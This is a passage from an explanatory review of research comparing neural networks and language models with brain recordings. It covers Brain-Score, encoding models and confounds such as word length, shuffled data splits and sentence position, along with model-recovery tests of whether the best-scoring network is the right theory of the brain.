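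Other laboratories repeated this comparison with many more networks. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf, DiCarlo and others turned it into a standard benchmark, Brain-Score, which ranks object-recognition networks by how brain-like they are. It combines scores for predicting neural recordings with scores for matching behaviour, such as which pictures people get wrong. Looking back in 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that across hundreds of model variants, the networks that recognised objects better also tended to match human behaviour and IT responses better. Such a ranking depends on good data, and the IT recordings are very reliable, with a ceiling of 0.82. However, model recovery tests have since shown that the best-scoring model can be the wrong one, so the top network is not necessarily the right theory of the brain.

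### From vision to language

Schrimpf and colleagues then applied the same approach to language. They took 43 existing language models, from simple tables of word vectors to transformers, and scored them on three sets of recordings from the brain's language network. GPT2-XL did best overall. The table's last column multiplies GPT2-XL's score by the ceiling to give the approximate raw correlation.

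| Recordings | People | Noise ceiling | GPT2-XL, share of ceiling | Raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading short passages | 10 | 0.32 | close to 100% | about 0.3 |
| ECoG, reading single sentences | 5 | 0.17 | close to 100% | about 0.17 |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 5 | 0.20 | 32% | about 0.06 |

The paper's best-known result, that the top models explained nearly 100% of the explainable variance, holds relative to the ceiling on two of the three datasets. But a raw correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about a tenth of the total variance, and 0.17 to about 3%. A model can reach a ceiling this low while leaving most activity in the language network unexplained, because the recordings are too noisy to show it or because people differ. The poor result on stories may be more informative. Schrimpf and colleagues thought it might reflect the need to follow a plot over a long stretch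 of text, which GPT-2 was not very good at.

They also found that models better at predicting the next word had higher neural predictivity, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged over the three datasets. Performance on a standard set of other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with neural predictivity. Models with higher neural predictivity also better predicted how long people spend reading each word (r = 0.65). The researchers concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

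The evidence for that conclusion is only suggestive. The 43 models differed in size, design and training data as well as in how well they predicted words, and any of these might be what matters. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledged that retraining many models from scratch on different tasks would be a better test, but it was too expensive at the time. Their results also suggest that design matters. GPT2-XL with random weights, before any training, still reached about 51% of the ceiling on average, while random word vectors of the same length, without the transformer, stayed below 15%. Researchers have since studied simpler explanations for scores like these, such as sentence length and position.

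### Language models early and late in training

A cleaner way to study the role of word prediction is to follow the same model through training, because its design stays constant while its ability grows. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this with eight models from Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. They tested 34 copies of each model, spread over about 300 billion tokens of text. To give every model the same number of units for predicting brain recordings, they picked the 128 that responded most selectively to sentences, which is how neuroscientists locate the language network in a person.

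Neural predictivity rose quickly, peaked after about 2 to 8 billion tokens (at most 3% of training), and then levelled off or fell. The models kept getting better at predicting the next word but not at predicting the brain, so the relationship from 2021 seems to hold only up to roughly human-level performance. The early rise coincided with the models learning grammar, which levelled off at around 4 billion tokens. World knowledge and reasoning came later, kept improving, and were more weakly connected to the brain scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues take this as evidence that the language network mainly handles the form of language, which fits the evidence from patients that language is separate from knowledge and reasoning. But anything a model learns early and then stops improving at would produce a similar curve, so the timing alone can't prove that grammar is responsible.

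An early peak makes a language model more plausible as a stand-in for a child, who hears far fewer words than a commercial model is trained on. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues had already found that models could predict brain responses after a developmentally realistic amount of training (*Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, 2024).

Researchers still disagree about whether larger models predict brain recordings better. Schrimpf and colleagues found that they do, and *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reaches the same conclusion. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that size was not a reliable guide when every model had the same number of units to predict with. A larger model ordinarily gives the regression more units to choose from, which can raise the score even if the model's processing is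 no closer to the brain's. Differences in what studies measure may also explain some of the disagreement. Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, compared 17 language models with recordings of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. They tested whether the models' layers go through the same sequence of computations as the brain does over time, and concluded that size and context both bring models closer to it. A model might well become more similar in the order of its steps without becoming better at predicting the average response to a sentence.

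### Models trained on brain recordings

The networks described so far learned from pictures or text, and researchers used brain data only to fit the final regression. With enough recordings, they can train the network itself to predict brain activity. This is how they make the digital twins described earlier. The newest twins are foundation models, which are large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to new cases.

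Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice, using a microscope that detects a fluorescent protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. The mice could run on a treadmill while they watched natural videos. Their model has a large shared core that turns video into features. Smaller parts correct for where the mouse is looking, account for its running and pupil size, and combine the features into a prediction of each neuron's activity.

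The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. For a new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the smaller parts. Less than 30 minutes of data per mouse was then enough for the model's predictions to reach a correlation above 65% of the ceiling for the typical neuron. Models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. Differences between mouse visual systems therefore seem fairly small compared with what those systems have in common.

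More impressively, the model also predicted responses to moving dots, flashing spots and drifting stripes, although it had learned only from natural videos. Wang and colleagues repeated a classic experiment on the model, finding the angle of edge that each neuron prefers. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the angle found in the model typically differed from the one measured in the mouse by 4 degrees. A twin this accurate can save hours of recording time. It can also stand in for tissue that no longer exists, as in one project where the researchers had to cut up the mouse's brain after the recordings to map its wiring. It is unclear how well the model would predict responses in a mouse running around freely, because all of the mice had their heads fixed in front of a screen.

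The largest model of this kind for human brains is Meta's TRIBE v2. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) used over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people doing things such as watching films and listening to stories. Three existing AI models process the video, sound and text, and a transformer combines their activations to predict the response at thousands of points on the brain's surface. The researchers trained TRIBE v2 on 25 people with many hours of scans each and kept the other 695 for testing. It beat a linear model that used the same activations, and its accuracy rose with more data and had not levelled off when they used all the data they had.

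For people outside the training set, the model's predictions matched the group's average response better than most individuals' scans did. In the dataset with the cleanest recordings, the correlation was near 0.4, about double that of a typical person's scan. This is possible because a single person's scan contains a lot of noise and the model's output doesn't. The researchers also ran well-known experiments on the model, such as showing it faces, places, bodies and written words, and it predicted strong responses in the brain areas neuroscientists associate with each.

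Those areas were a natural place to start, but a model of the brain should pass other tests too. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the evaluation left out some of the best-established facts about the senses. For instance, neighbouring parts of the early visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of what a person sees, and the auditory cortex has a similar map for pitch. According to the audit, the visual map is a concern because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole picture and so may lose information about where things are. Researchers who want to run an experiment on the model instead of on people would need to check that it can represent what they are varying.

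Yamins and colleagues discovered that a network trained only to recognise objects could predict IT responses. Researchers expect a network trained on brain recordings to predict such recordings, so its success gives them little evidence about whether learning to recognise objects or predict words would lead to a brain-like system. TRIBE v2 falls between these two cases because its three AI models were not trained on brain data, but the transformer on top of them was.

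### Letting the model choose the stimuli

In all of these tests, people chose the stimuli and the model predicted the responses. A more demanding test is to use the encoding model to search for stimuli that should produce an unusually strong or weak response, then measure a real brain's responses to them. The search will tend to find stimuli for which the model is badly wrong, if there are any, because a large error can make the predicted response extreme. A model that relied on some accidental feature of the original stimuli would probably fail this test.

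The calculation that adjusts a network's weights in training can also adjust an image's pixels to raise the predicted neural response. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network in a similar way to generate images that pushed the activity of chosen sites in monkey area V4 beyond naturally occurring levels. The researchers could also control the sites independently to some extent, for example by trying to raise one site's activity without raising that of the others. This is harder than finding an image that excites every site, and they describe the method as not yet perfect.

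Tuckute and colleagues did something similar with sentences. They used the encoding model described above to predict the language network's response to about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other sources. They kept the 250 with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest, and showed them to three new people, mixed in with the original 1,000. The sentences with the highest predictions produced responses 85.7% higher than the original sentences did, and those with the lowest produced responses 97.5% lower. The model had not been fitted to the new sentences or the new people, so this is much better evidence for it than a correlation on held-out data from the same five readers.

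The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a second experiment, four other people read the sentences in blocks that each contained only one kind. Sentences predicted to produce a strong response then raised it by only 12.9%, while those predicted to produce a weak response still reduced it by 56.6%. The researchers also tried changing random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response, much as Bashivan and colleagues did with pixels. This raised responses by 57% in two people but failed to lower them, probably because many of the altered sentences read like lists of words, which the encoding model had not been trained on.

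"We were sitting on the couch" was among the sentences with the lowest predicted responses, and "Turin loves me not, nor will" was among those with the highest. When Tuckute and colleagues had people rate the sentences, they found that much of the difference was explained by how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. A far simpler model given only those two ratings might have chosen sentences that worked nearly as well. Success at controlling the language network's overall response is therefore good evidence that GPT2-XL's activations contain what drives that response, but it does not show whether the brain computes it in a similar way.

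## What else can produce a high prediction score

A language model's activations encode word meaning, word frequency and sentence length, among other things, and the regression in an encoding model will use any of this information that improves its predictions. As *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out, a good score does not show which components of the activations carry the useful information. In several well-known cases, that information has turned out to be fairly trivial.

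### Word length and the auditory cortex

Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the early auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. According to Toneva, this is because words with more letters usually have more phonemes (speech sounds). The language model encodes the letters, and the regression can use them to predict the auditory cortex's response to the phonemes.

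It is easy to work out how strong a borrowed correlation like this can be. Let l be the number of letters, p the number of phonemes and y the brain's response. If the relationships are linear, and letters are related to the response only through phonemes, then

r(l, y) = r(l, p) × r(p, y)

If, hypothetically, letter count had a correlation of 0.9 with phoneme count, and phoneme count had a correlation of 0.5 with the response, letter count would predict the response with a correlation of 0.45, nearly as well as phoneme count does.

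Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, tested the explanation on fMRI recordings of six people who had both read and listened to the same stories. They used three text models and two speech models. For each simple feature, such as the number of letters, they fitted a regression that predicted the model's activations from the feature, and then subtracted the prediction:

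remaining activations = activations − feature × fitted weights

They then fitted the encoding model again on the remaining activations. If the score fell, the feature had contributed to it.

In the early auditory cortex, removing letter count alone cut the text models' scores by more than 30%, and removing word count cut them by more than 25%. Simple text features together accounted for nearly the whole score. (Toneva has since written that prediction "immediately vanished" when her group perturbed the word-length information in a model, a stronger effect than removing letter count had here.) In the regions that process both written and spoken language, the text models kept most of their score, so the removal method does not eliminate prediction everywhere.

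The speech models showed the opposite pattern. After the researchers removed simple features of sound and text, these models kept a good part of their score in the early auditory cortex but fell to chance in the language regions. Their original scores in the language regions had looked respectable enough that someone might have chosen a speech model to study how people understand sentences, even though it predicted nothing there beyond what those features explained.

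The removal method is linear, so some information about word length probably stays in the activations, but a linear encoding model would have trouble using it. A bigger limitation is that researchers have to know which features to remove, and they can't list them for a region whose function is unknown. Toneva says her group caught the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well.

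### Sentences from the same passage

Temporal autocorrelation in the recordings can also produce a high score. The fMRI signal changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the stimulus, so measurements taken close together tend to be similar whatever the person is reading. If researchers shuffle the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, neighboring measurements end up in both sets, which greatly inflates the score.

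A model that contains only which passage each sentence belongs to can look like a good model of the brain if the data are split by shuffling sentences. Suppose someone reads two passages of four sentences each, and one voxel's responses are 1.2, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.2 for the first passage and 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 for the second. A shuffled split might hold out the third sentence of each. The model can then average the other three responses in each passage to predict 1.17 and 0.43, which are close to the real values of 1.3 and 0.3. If researchers instead use a contiguous split and hold out the whole first passage, the model has no other responses from that passage to average. A language model can benefit from the same shortcut, because sentences from one passage share a topic and so produce similar activations.

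In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) turned this toy model into a real baseline. They gave each sentence a list of numbers that overlapped with those of its neighbours in the passage but not with those of sentences in other passages. They tested the baseline on the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used in 2021 with shuffled splits. On fMRI recordings from two experiments in which people read passages, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. On recordings of people listening to stories, it explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL. The baseline is designed to score zero with contiguous splits.

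Shuffling inflates some scores more than others, which makes comparisons between models or layers unreliable. With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL's early and late layers predicted the passage data best, but with contiguous splits the middle layers did. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split were negatively correlated (−0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other), so using shuffled splits would have nearly reversed a researcher's ranking of which layers are most like the brain.

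The same group (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) retested the main conclusions from 2021 in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, using contiguous splits and 36 of the original 43 models. Models that were better at predicting the next word no longer predicted the brain significantly better, unless the comparison included static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context and did badly at both kinds of prediction. This removes most of the support these datasets gave to the idea that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. Hosseini and colleagues also used shuffled splits when they found that a child's worth of training is enough. AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided the problem by holding out whole topics.

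GPT-type models had also seemed better than models such as BERT, which read a sentence in both directions. Part of that advantage came from the common practice of using only the activations at the last token. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's activations can reflect the whole sentence, so this practice suits GPT but leaves out much of the useful information in BERT's activations. On the passage data, GPT-type models were significantly better in 51.1% of the pairwise comparisons when only the last token was used, but in less than 10% when Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed over all the tokens.

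Language has a kind of autocorrelation too, since neighbouring words are related. Some researchers had found that the vector for an upcoming word helps to predict brain activity before the word begins, and took this as a sign that the brain anticipates the word. *Language Models*, a commentary in the journal eLife, discusses how Schönmann and colleagues tested this argument. They applied the same analysis to word vectors and to the acoustics of speech, neither of which can predict upcoming words, and found the same effect. The usual statistical corrections did not remove it.

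### Position, word rate and single words

A contiguous split deals with slow drifts in the signal, but some simple features carry over from one passage to another. A first sentence is a first sentence in every passage. Feghhi and colleagues therefore built up a model of the passage data step by step, starting with each sentence's position and its number of words. They then added static word vectors, vectors that separate the senses of a word (a computer mouse from the animal) and a representation of sentence structure. At each step they calculated how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL the simple features could also explain:

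share = 1 − [R²(simple + GPT2-XL) − R²(simple)] / R²(GPT2-XL)

Here R² is the fraction of variance explained in held-out data. If GPT2-XL alone explains 4%, the simple features alone explain 3%, and the two together explain 3.8%, then GPT2-XL adds 0.8 percentage points to the simple features. The share is 1 − 0.8/4, or 80%.

| Features in the simple model | Share, experiment 1 | Share, experiment 2 |
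|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| … plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| … plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| … plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

These are shares of a small amount. GPT2-XL alone explained only 3.2% of the variance in the first experiment and 3.7% in the second.

Schrimpf and colleagues had suggested that untrained models score so well because the transformer design itself makes a model more brain-like. Using the same approach, Feghhi and colleagues showed that sentence position and length accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained model explained in one experiment and 100% in the other. They also explained how a model with random weights can encode length and position. The nonlinear function in the feed-forward part turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly above zero. Each token therefore adds a small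 positive amount, and when researchers sum over the tokens, a longer sentence gets a larger total. GPT-2 encodes position by adding a vector for each position in the text, and this vector is the same every time even if its values are random.

Hadidi and colleagues extended this to all three datasets with a baseline of position and word rate (how many words fall within each measurement). For the passage data, they also added static word vectors. The baseline accounted for over 85% of the variance that the trained GPT2-XL explained in the passage data, over 80% in the ECoG recordings and nearly all of it in the story data. Adding GPT2-XL to the baseline significantly improved the predictions for about 3.4% of voxels, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the brain regions in the story data. Three other language models gave similar results.

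So the trained models still explain a little that the simpler features do not. They beat static word vectors on all three datasets, and on the passage data GPT2-XL still scored significantly higher than the baseline with two of the three ways of combining tokens. Some of what word position explains may also reflect language processing rather than an artefact. In the ECoG recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the person builds up the meaning of the sentence, and position could be a proxy for that process. When two sets of features explain the same variance, we cannot tell from the calculation which one the brain is responding to. The calculation does show that these three datasets are poor evidence for anything specific about language models.

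### Larger datasets and other controls

Neuroscientists who use encoding models have mostly accepted the criticism of shuffled splits but dispute how widely it applies. In *Open reviews* (2025), one of them reviewed the 2025 preprint by Hadidi and colleagues. The reviewer calls the paper "unequivocally correct" about certain errors, then lists more than a dozen studies by several laboratories that had already used contiguous splits or a separate test story. The reviewer also argues that the three datasets are small and odd, with passages and isolated sentences that were nothing like ordinary stories. Other researchers had found that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better in much larger samples, including one with fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95.

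The reviewer also raised a problem with voxel selection. Schrimpf and colleagues analysed only voxels that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonwords. This may favour voxels that respond strongly to every sentence, but an encoding model needs responses that differ between sentences. Simple baselines might compare less well with a language model in other parts of the brain.

The published paper is more cautious than the preprint. The preprint's abstract, under the title *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, attributed the connections on these datasets largely to fragile methods and confounds. The 2026 version says that some of the apparent similarity arose this way and that many studies avoid the pitfalls. Hadidi and colleagues checked 28 language studies that used other datasets and found only one with shuffled splits. They also acknowledge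 that studies with larger samples and longer stories often find the link with next-word prediction. However, few of those studies controlled for position, and they are worth repeating with that control because the fMRI signal tends to drift at the start of a story.

Other replies try to rule out particular alternatives. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026), a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, addresses the worry that anything with enough dimensions will correlate with brain data. The correlations with fMRI survived when Parra reduced the number of dimensions, and they also appeared with new similarity measures. They were specific to models trained on human language. However, they depended on positional encoding, which gives a transformer information about word order. This could be a sign of real language processing, since a transformer needs word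 order to make sense of a sentence, but we would also expect it if position accounted for much of the correlation.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) supports the point about human language with two controls. Models trained on Python code predicted brain activity hardly better than models with random weights, although the code contained 98% of the words in the test passages, so seeing the words in training is not enough. The researchers also trained a model on stories in which they consistently replaced each content word with its own invented word, preserving the grammar and the patterns of which words occur together. Its average score was 0.115, compared with 0.107 for the model trained on the original stories. The patterns of a natural language therefore seem to matter more than familiar words. But the scores were based on the same fMRI data that Hadidi and colleagues consider unsuitable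 for separating linguistic features, so the result needs repeating on better recordings.

### Layers and attention heads

If a language model and the brain process a sentence through similar stages, the model's early layers should best predict brain regions that handle early stages, and its later layers should best predict regions that handle later ones. Several studies have reported this pattern. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for it in fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French, in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They mainly used versions of BERT, which predicted activity in much the same areas in all three languages, so the predictions are unlikely to result from an accident of English spelling or word order.

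However, the predictions hardly changed from layer to layer, and the layers did not match stages of processing in the cortex. The full models also did not consistently outperform static word vectors. Yang and colleagues tested two popular explanations for why some layers score higher than others. One was surprisal, −log P(word | earlier words), which is large when a word is unexpected. The other was intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions a layer's activations use. Neither measure rose and fell with the brain scores across layers.

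Yang and colleagues suggest that the scores mostly reflect information that survives from the first layer to the last. This would fit a transformer's design, since much of the information about the original word can remain in the residual stream. They averaged the recordings within 416 fairly large regions, which may have blurred finer differences between layers, but a strong hierarchy across the whole cortex should still have been visible.

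Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, asked whether the parts of a model that most resemble the brain are the parts responsible for its performance. Researchers had recorded people's EEG and eye movements as they looked at seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and worked out the eighth, in this case B. Seventeen language models did the same task with words or symbols. Pinier and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare how each attention head and the human EEG distinguished the eight types of pattern.

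They then measured how much each head mattered for the answer by scrambling the pattern in the prompt, inserting the head's output from an intact prompt, and recording how far the probability of the right answer recovered. This effect was almost uncorrelated with similarity to the brain. The average correlation across the 17 models was 0.017, and the highest in any model was 0.077.

Switching heads off gave a slightly less stark result. Removing the heads that mattered most in the first test lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. For the most brain-like heads, the largest extra loss was 12.8 points, and it took removing about twice as many heads. Still, removing brain-like heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so they do contribute to accuracy.

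One common kind of brain-like head attended to the odd one out, such as the lone B, where people also tended to look. Removing these heads harmed the models less than removing random ones, so noticing the unusual item apparently differs from working out the rule. Noticing may have stood out partly because the researchers took the EEG data from the moments when people's eyes landed on an icon and averaged the data over the group. Eight patterns also give only 28 pairs to compare. Recordings from inside the brain areas that work out the rule might match different heads.

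Two vision networks can give the same outputs and still get very different brain scores. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) started with the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard and changed its weights while holding its outputs fixed. These changes could raise or lower the network's score for monkey IT by as much as switching to a different architecture would.

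The best evidence on the other side comes from Merlin and Toneva (2026). In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, they trained language models to predict brain recordings poorly and compared them with closely matched models that kept the ability. The first group became substantially worse at language tasks. Whatever lets a model predict the brain must therefore overlap with what it needs for language. That would be surprising if the scores came only from sentence length and drift. The overlap could still be in fairly basic information, such as word meanings. Merlin and Toneva changed whole models, whereas Pinier and colleagues removed individual heads, so both findings could be correct.

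### An all-or-nothing test

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes that a model should have to pass several tests at once before anyone calls it brain-like. Under this rule, which Jia calls L-PACT, each comparison between a model and a brain gets a 1 or a 0 on six conditions, and the result is their product:

G = g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄ × c × ρ

The first four test whether the model predicts held-out recordings, whether its pattern of scores across brain sites resembles the pattern between brains, whether removing a particular kind of information worsens the predictions it should worsen, and whether the result is large relative to the reliability of the recordings. The last two require the result to beat strict controls and hold up across recording sessions. The controls include random features with the same autocorrelation and the model's own activations shifted in time.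 If any of the six is 0, G is 0.

Jia applied the rule to existing ECoG, MEG and other recordings of people following films, a podcast and stories. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. Because a test that nothing passes may be faulty, Jia also tried cases that should pass. Simulated data with a planted signal passed the first four conditions. Real brain recordings, used in place of a language model, passed the test of patterns across sites in one dataset but not in another. Jia did not run the prediction and information-removal tests on them, so no real brain has passed the full test either.

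A rule like this will also miss many real effects. If a true similarity had an 80% chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions were independent, it would meet all six only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). A more worrying problem is that only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the prediction stage had a positive correlation with the recordings before any controls. Other laboratories routinely get positive predictions from language models, so the encoding models in this analysis may have been weak.

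Jia's follow-up a month later, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), also supports this. It returned to the same three main datasets and found that 67 of 432 comparisons met a controlled test of prediction alone, where none had in May. L-PACT is one author's reanalysis of data that others had already processed, so its result of zero should be treated as weak evidence about language models. The separate conditions are more useful than the product, because researchers who use them must say which kind of similarity they have found.

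### Prediction and explanation

In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares prediction without understanding to epicycles. Astronomers used these circles upon circles for a thousand years to calculate the positions of the planets, and the calculations worked even though the planets do not move that way.

The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds after someone intervenes. For example, the drug L-DOPA relieves Parkinson's symptoms by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm could use patients' headaches to predict how much the drug is helping them. If the patients then take Tylenol, the headaches go away but the relief from Parkinson's stays, so the algorithm fails. A prediction based on dopamine would still work.

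Tuckute and colleagues ran roughly this kind of test when they used their encoding model to choose new sentences, and the model passed. The essay also argues, however, that holding up under an intervention is necessary for a causal explanation but not enough to reveal the mechanism. To find the mechanism, researchers have to measure and manipulate the system's parts.

Oota and colleagues could remove letter count from the network with a few lines of code, but nobody can remove the response to phonemes from a volunteer's auditory cortex. Researchers can instead choose words that break the usual link between spelling and sound. "Though" has six letters and two phonemes, while "taxi" has four letters and five phonemes. An encoding model that relied on letter count would predict a stronger response in the auditory cortex to words like "though", and a scan could show that the response is stronger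 to words like "taxi".

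## Whether the best-scoring model is the right one

Researchers can use words like "though" and "taxi" to expose one particular shortcut. But even after removing every shortcut they know of, they usually have several networks with one score each, and they tend to treat the highest-scoring network as the best theory of the brain. That makes sense only if their method of comparison would pick out the right network when it was among the candidates.

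### Model recovery

Nobody knows the right answer for a real brain, so researchers test the method on data from a source they do know. This is called model recovery, and it works as follows:

1. Choose one of the candidate models and use it to generate data, ideally with realistic noise.
2. Score all the candidates on these data, including the one that generated them, just as if the data had come from a brain.
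3. See whether the model that generated the data gets the best score.
4. Repeat with each of the other candidates as the generator.

Recovery accuracy is the share of runs in which the true model scores highest. With 20 candidates, guessing would give 5%. Low accuracy means the method can't tell the models apart, so its choice on real data is unreliable too. It isn't evidence against any of the models, since one of them was correct by construction in every run. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, compare recovery accuracy to statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects a real effect. They add that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, because in a real study the true model, the brain itself, is never among the candidates.

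### A known network in place of the brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) begin *System Identification of Neural Systems* by noting that trained networks with very different designs get almost the same Brain-Score results on recordings from macaques. In inferior temporal cortex (IT), the standard deviation of scores across networks was only 0.016. Either the designs are about equally good models of the visual system, or the scores can't be used to tell which are better.

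To find out, they replaced the monkey with each of six networks in turn. Three were convolutional, one was a transformer, one (CORnet-S) was recurrent, and one mixed information between patches of the image using ordinary fully connected layers. They sampled 3,000 units from each layer and used the 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects from the Brain-Score IT data to test which of the six designs best predicted the units' responses. For every design except the last, the correct candidate was a second copy of the network, trained from different random weights. This was much easier than a real experiment, because there was no noise and the right design was always among the candidates.

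Han and colleagues report their results layer by layer. With linear regression, the right design had the highest median score for most layers, but a wrong design scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. The regression sometimes identified ResNet18 as CORnet-S, a recurrent network, although ResNet18 has no recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who got the same scores from a monkey might have concluded that the visual system relies on recurrence.

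CKA ranked the right design first for the networks tested, although sometimes only narrowly. But AlKhamissi and colleagues' test with random tokens showed that it can't safely replace regression in every case.

The choice of pictures also affected the results. Han and colleagues measured how clearly the right design stood out with an identifiability index:

index = (right score − mean wrong score) / (right score + mean wrong score)

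If the right design scored 0.8 and the others averaged 0.6, the index would be 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. Photographs and synthetic objects gave a higher index than pictures of texture and noise for every target network. Yet Brain-Score used texture and noise pictures to compare models of V1 and V2, the earliest visual areas in the cortex. The texture and noise set had only 135 pictures, while each of the other sets had at least 3,000, which may explain some of the difference in the index. Photographs from the web worked as well as those from the networks' own training set, or better, so the pictures don't have to match a network's training data.

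Neuroscientists often care more about a general principle, such as whether the brain does something like attention, than about the exact network. So Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers on three new targets, this time leaving the target's own design out of the candidates. The table gives the number of layers for which the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

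| Target | Layers included | No clear difference, CKA | No clear difference, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 24 | 7 | 1 |

Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks overlapped in almost all layers. A laboratory that compared one transformer with one convolutional network could easily have misjudged which type scored higher on average.

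They also noticed that AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet. This suggests that the score would not have been noticeably higher even if the monkey's visual cortex were an AlexNet, so we may learn little by raising these scores further.

### Twenty models and 4.5 million judgments

Real data are noisy, so recovery should usually be harder than it was for Han and colleagues. Avitan and Golan added realistic noise. They used human behaviour instead of brain recordings because behaviour is easier to simulate. In their dataset, people saw three photographs of objects and chose the odd one out. Two people shown the same three agree only about two-thirds of the time.

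Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million of these choices. For each network, they learned a matrix W that remixes the activations X to give a similarity for every pair of pictures:

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

The odd one out should be the picture that does not belong to the most similar pair. For pictures a, b and c, the probability of choosing a is

P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

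where T sets how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan adjusted T so that each network's simulated choices were as inconsistent as real people's. They then generated new choices from one network at a time, fitted all 20 networks to them from scratch, and checked which network best predicted choices it had not seen.

With a few thousand simulated choices, the true model scored best less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, a typical number for an experiment, it scored best less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, the rate levelled off near 70%. They also tried to identify only the kind of training the true model had received (with labels, without labels, or with pictures paired with text), and succeeded 73.7% of the time.

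Recovery did not improve when every network had the same 500 dimensions, so the size of W does not seem to be the main problem. Size could matter because a network with 1,000 units gets a matrix with a million adjustable numbers, and larger networks might win just by being more flexible. The bigger problem seems to be that fitting pulls all the networks towards the same human pattern of similarities, which removes many of the differences between them. The networks that fitting had changed most were the hardest to recover, probably because a network that starts far from the human pattern has to relearn a large change from the simulated choices, while a rival that starts closer has less to learn. One version of CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, started close to the human pattern and often won when another network had generated the data.

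Restricting or omitting W makes the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's choices. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the real human choices, and none was significantly better than all the others. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) found something similar with brain data in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*. Fitting improved the match between networks and human IT by 124%, after which a wide range of networks did well.

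Avitan and Golan caution that their percentages may not carry over to neural recordings, which contain many continuous values per picture instead of one choice out of three. Others doubt that the trade-off is unavoidable. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose allowing only the kinds of mapping needed to predict one animal's responses from another's, and applying them both from model to brain and from brain to model. They report that this predicts neural activity very accurately while still separating different mechanisms. The two results are compatible, since Avitan and Golan tested ordinary linear maps and also recommend stricter ones based on how individuals differ.

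### High similarity for the wrong reason

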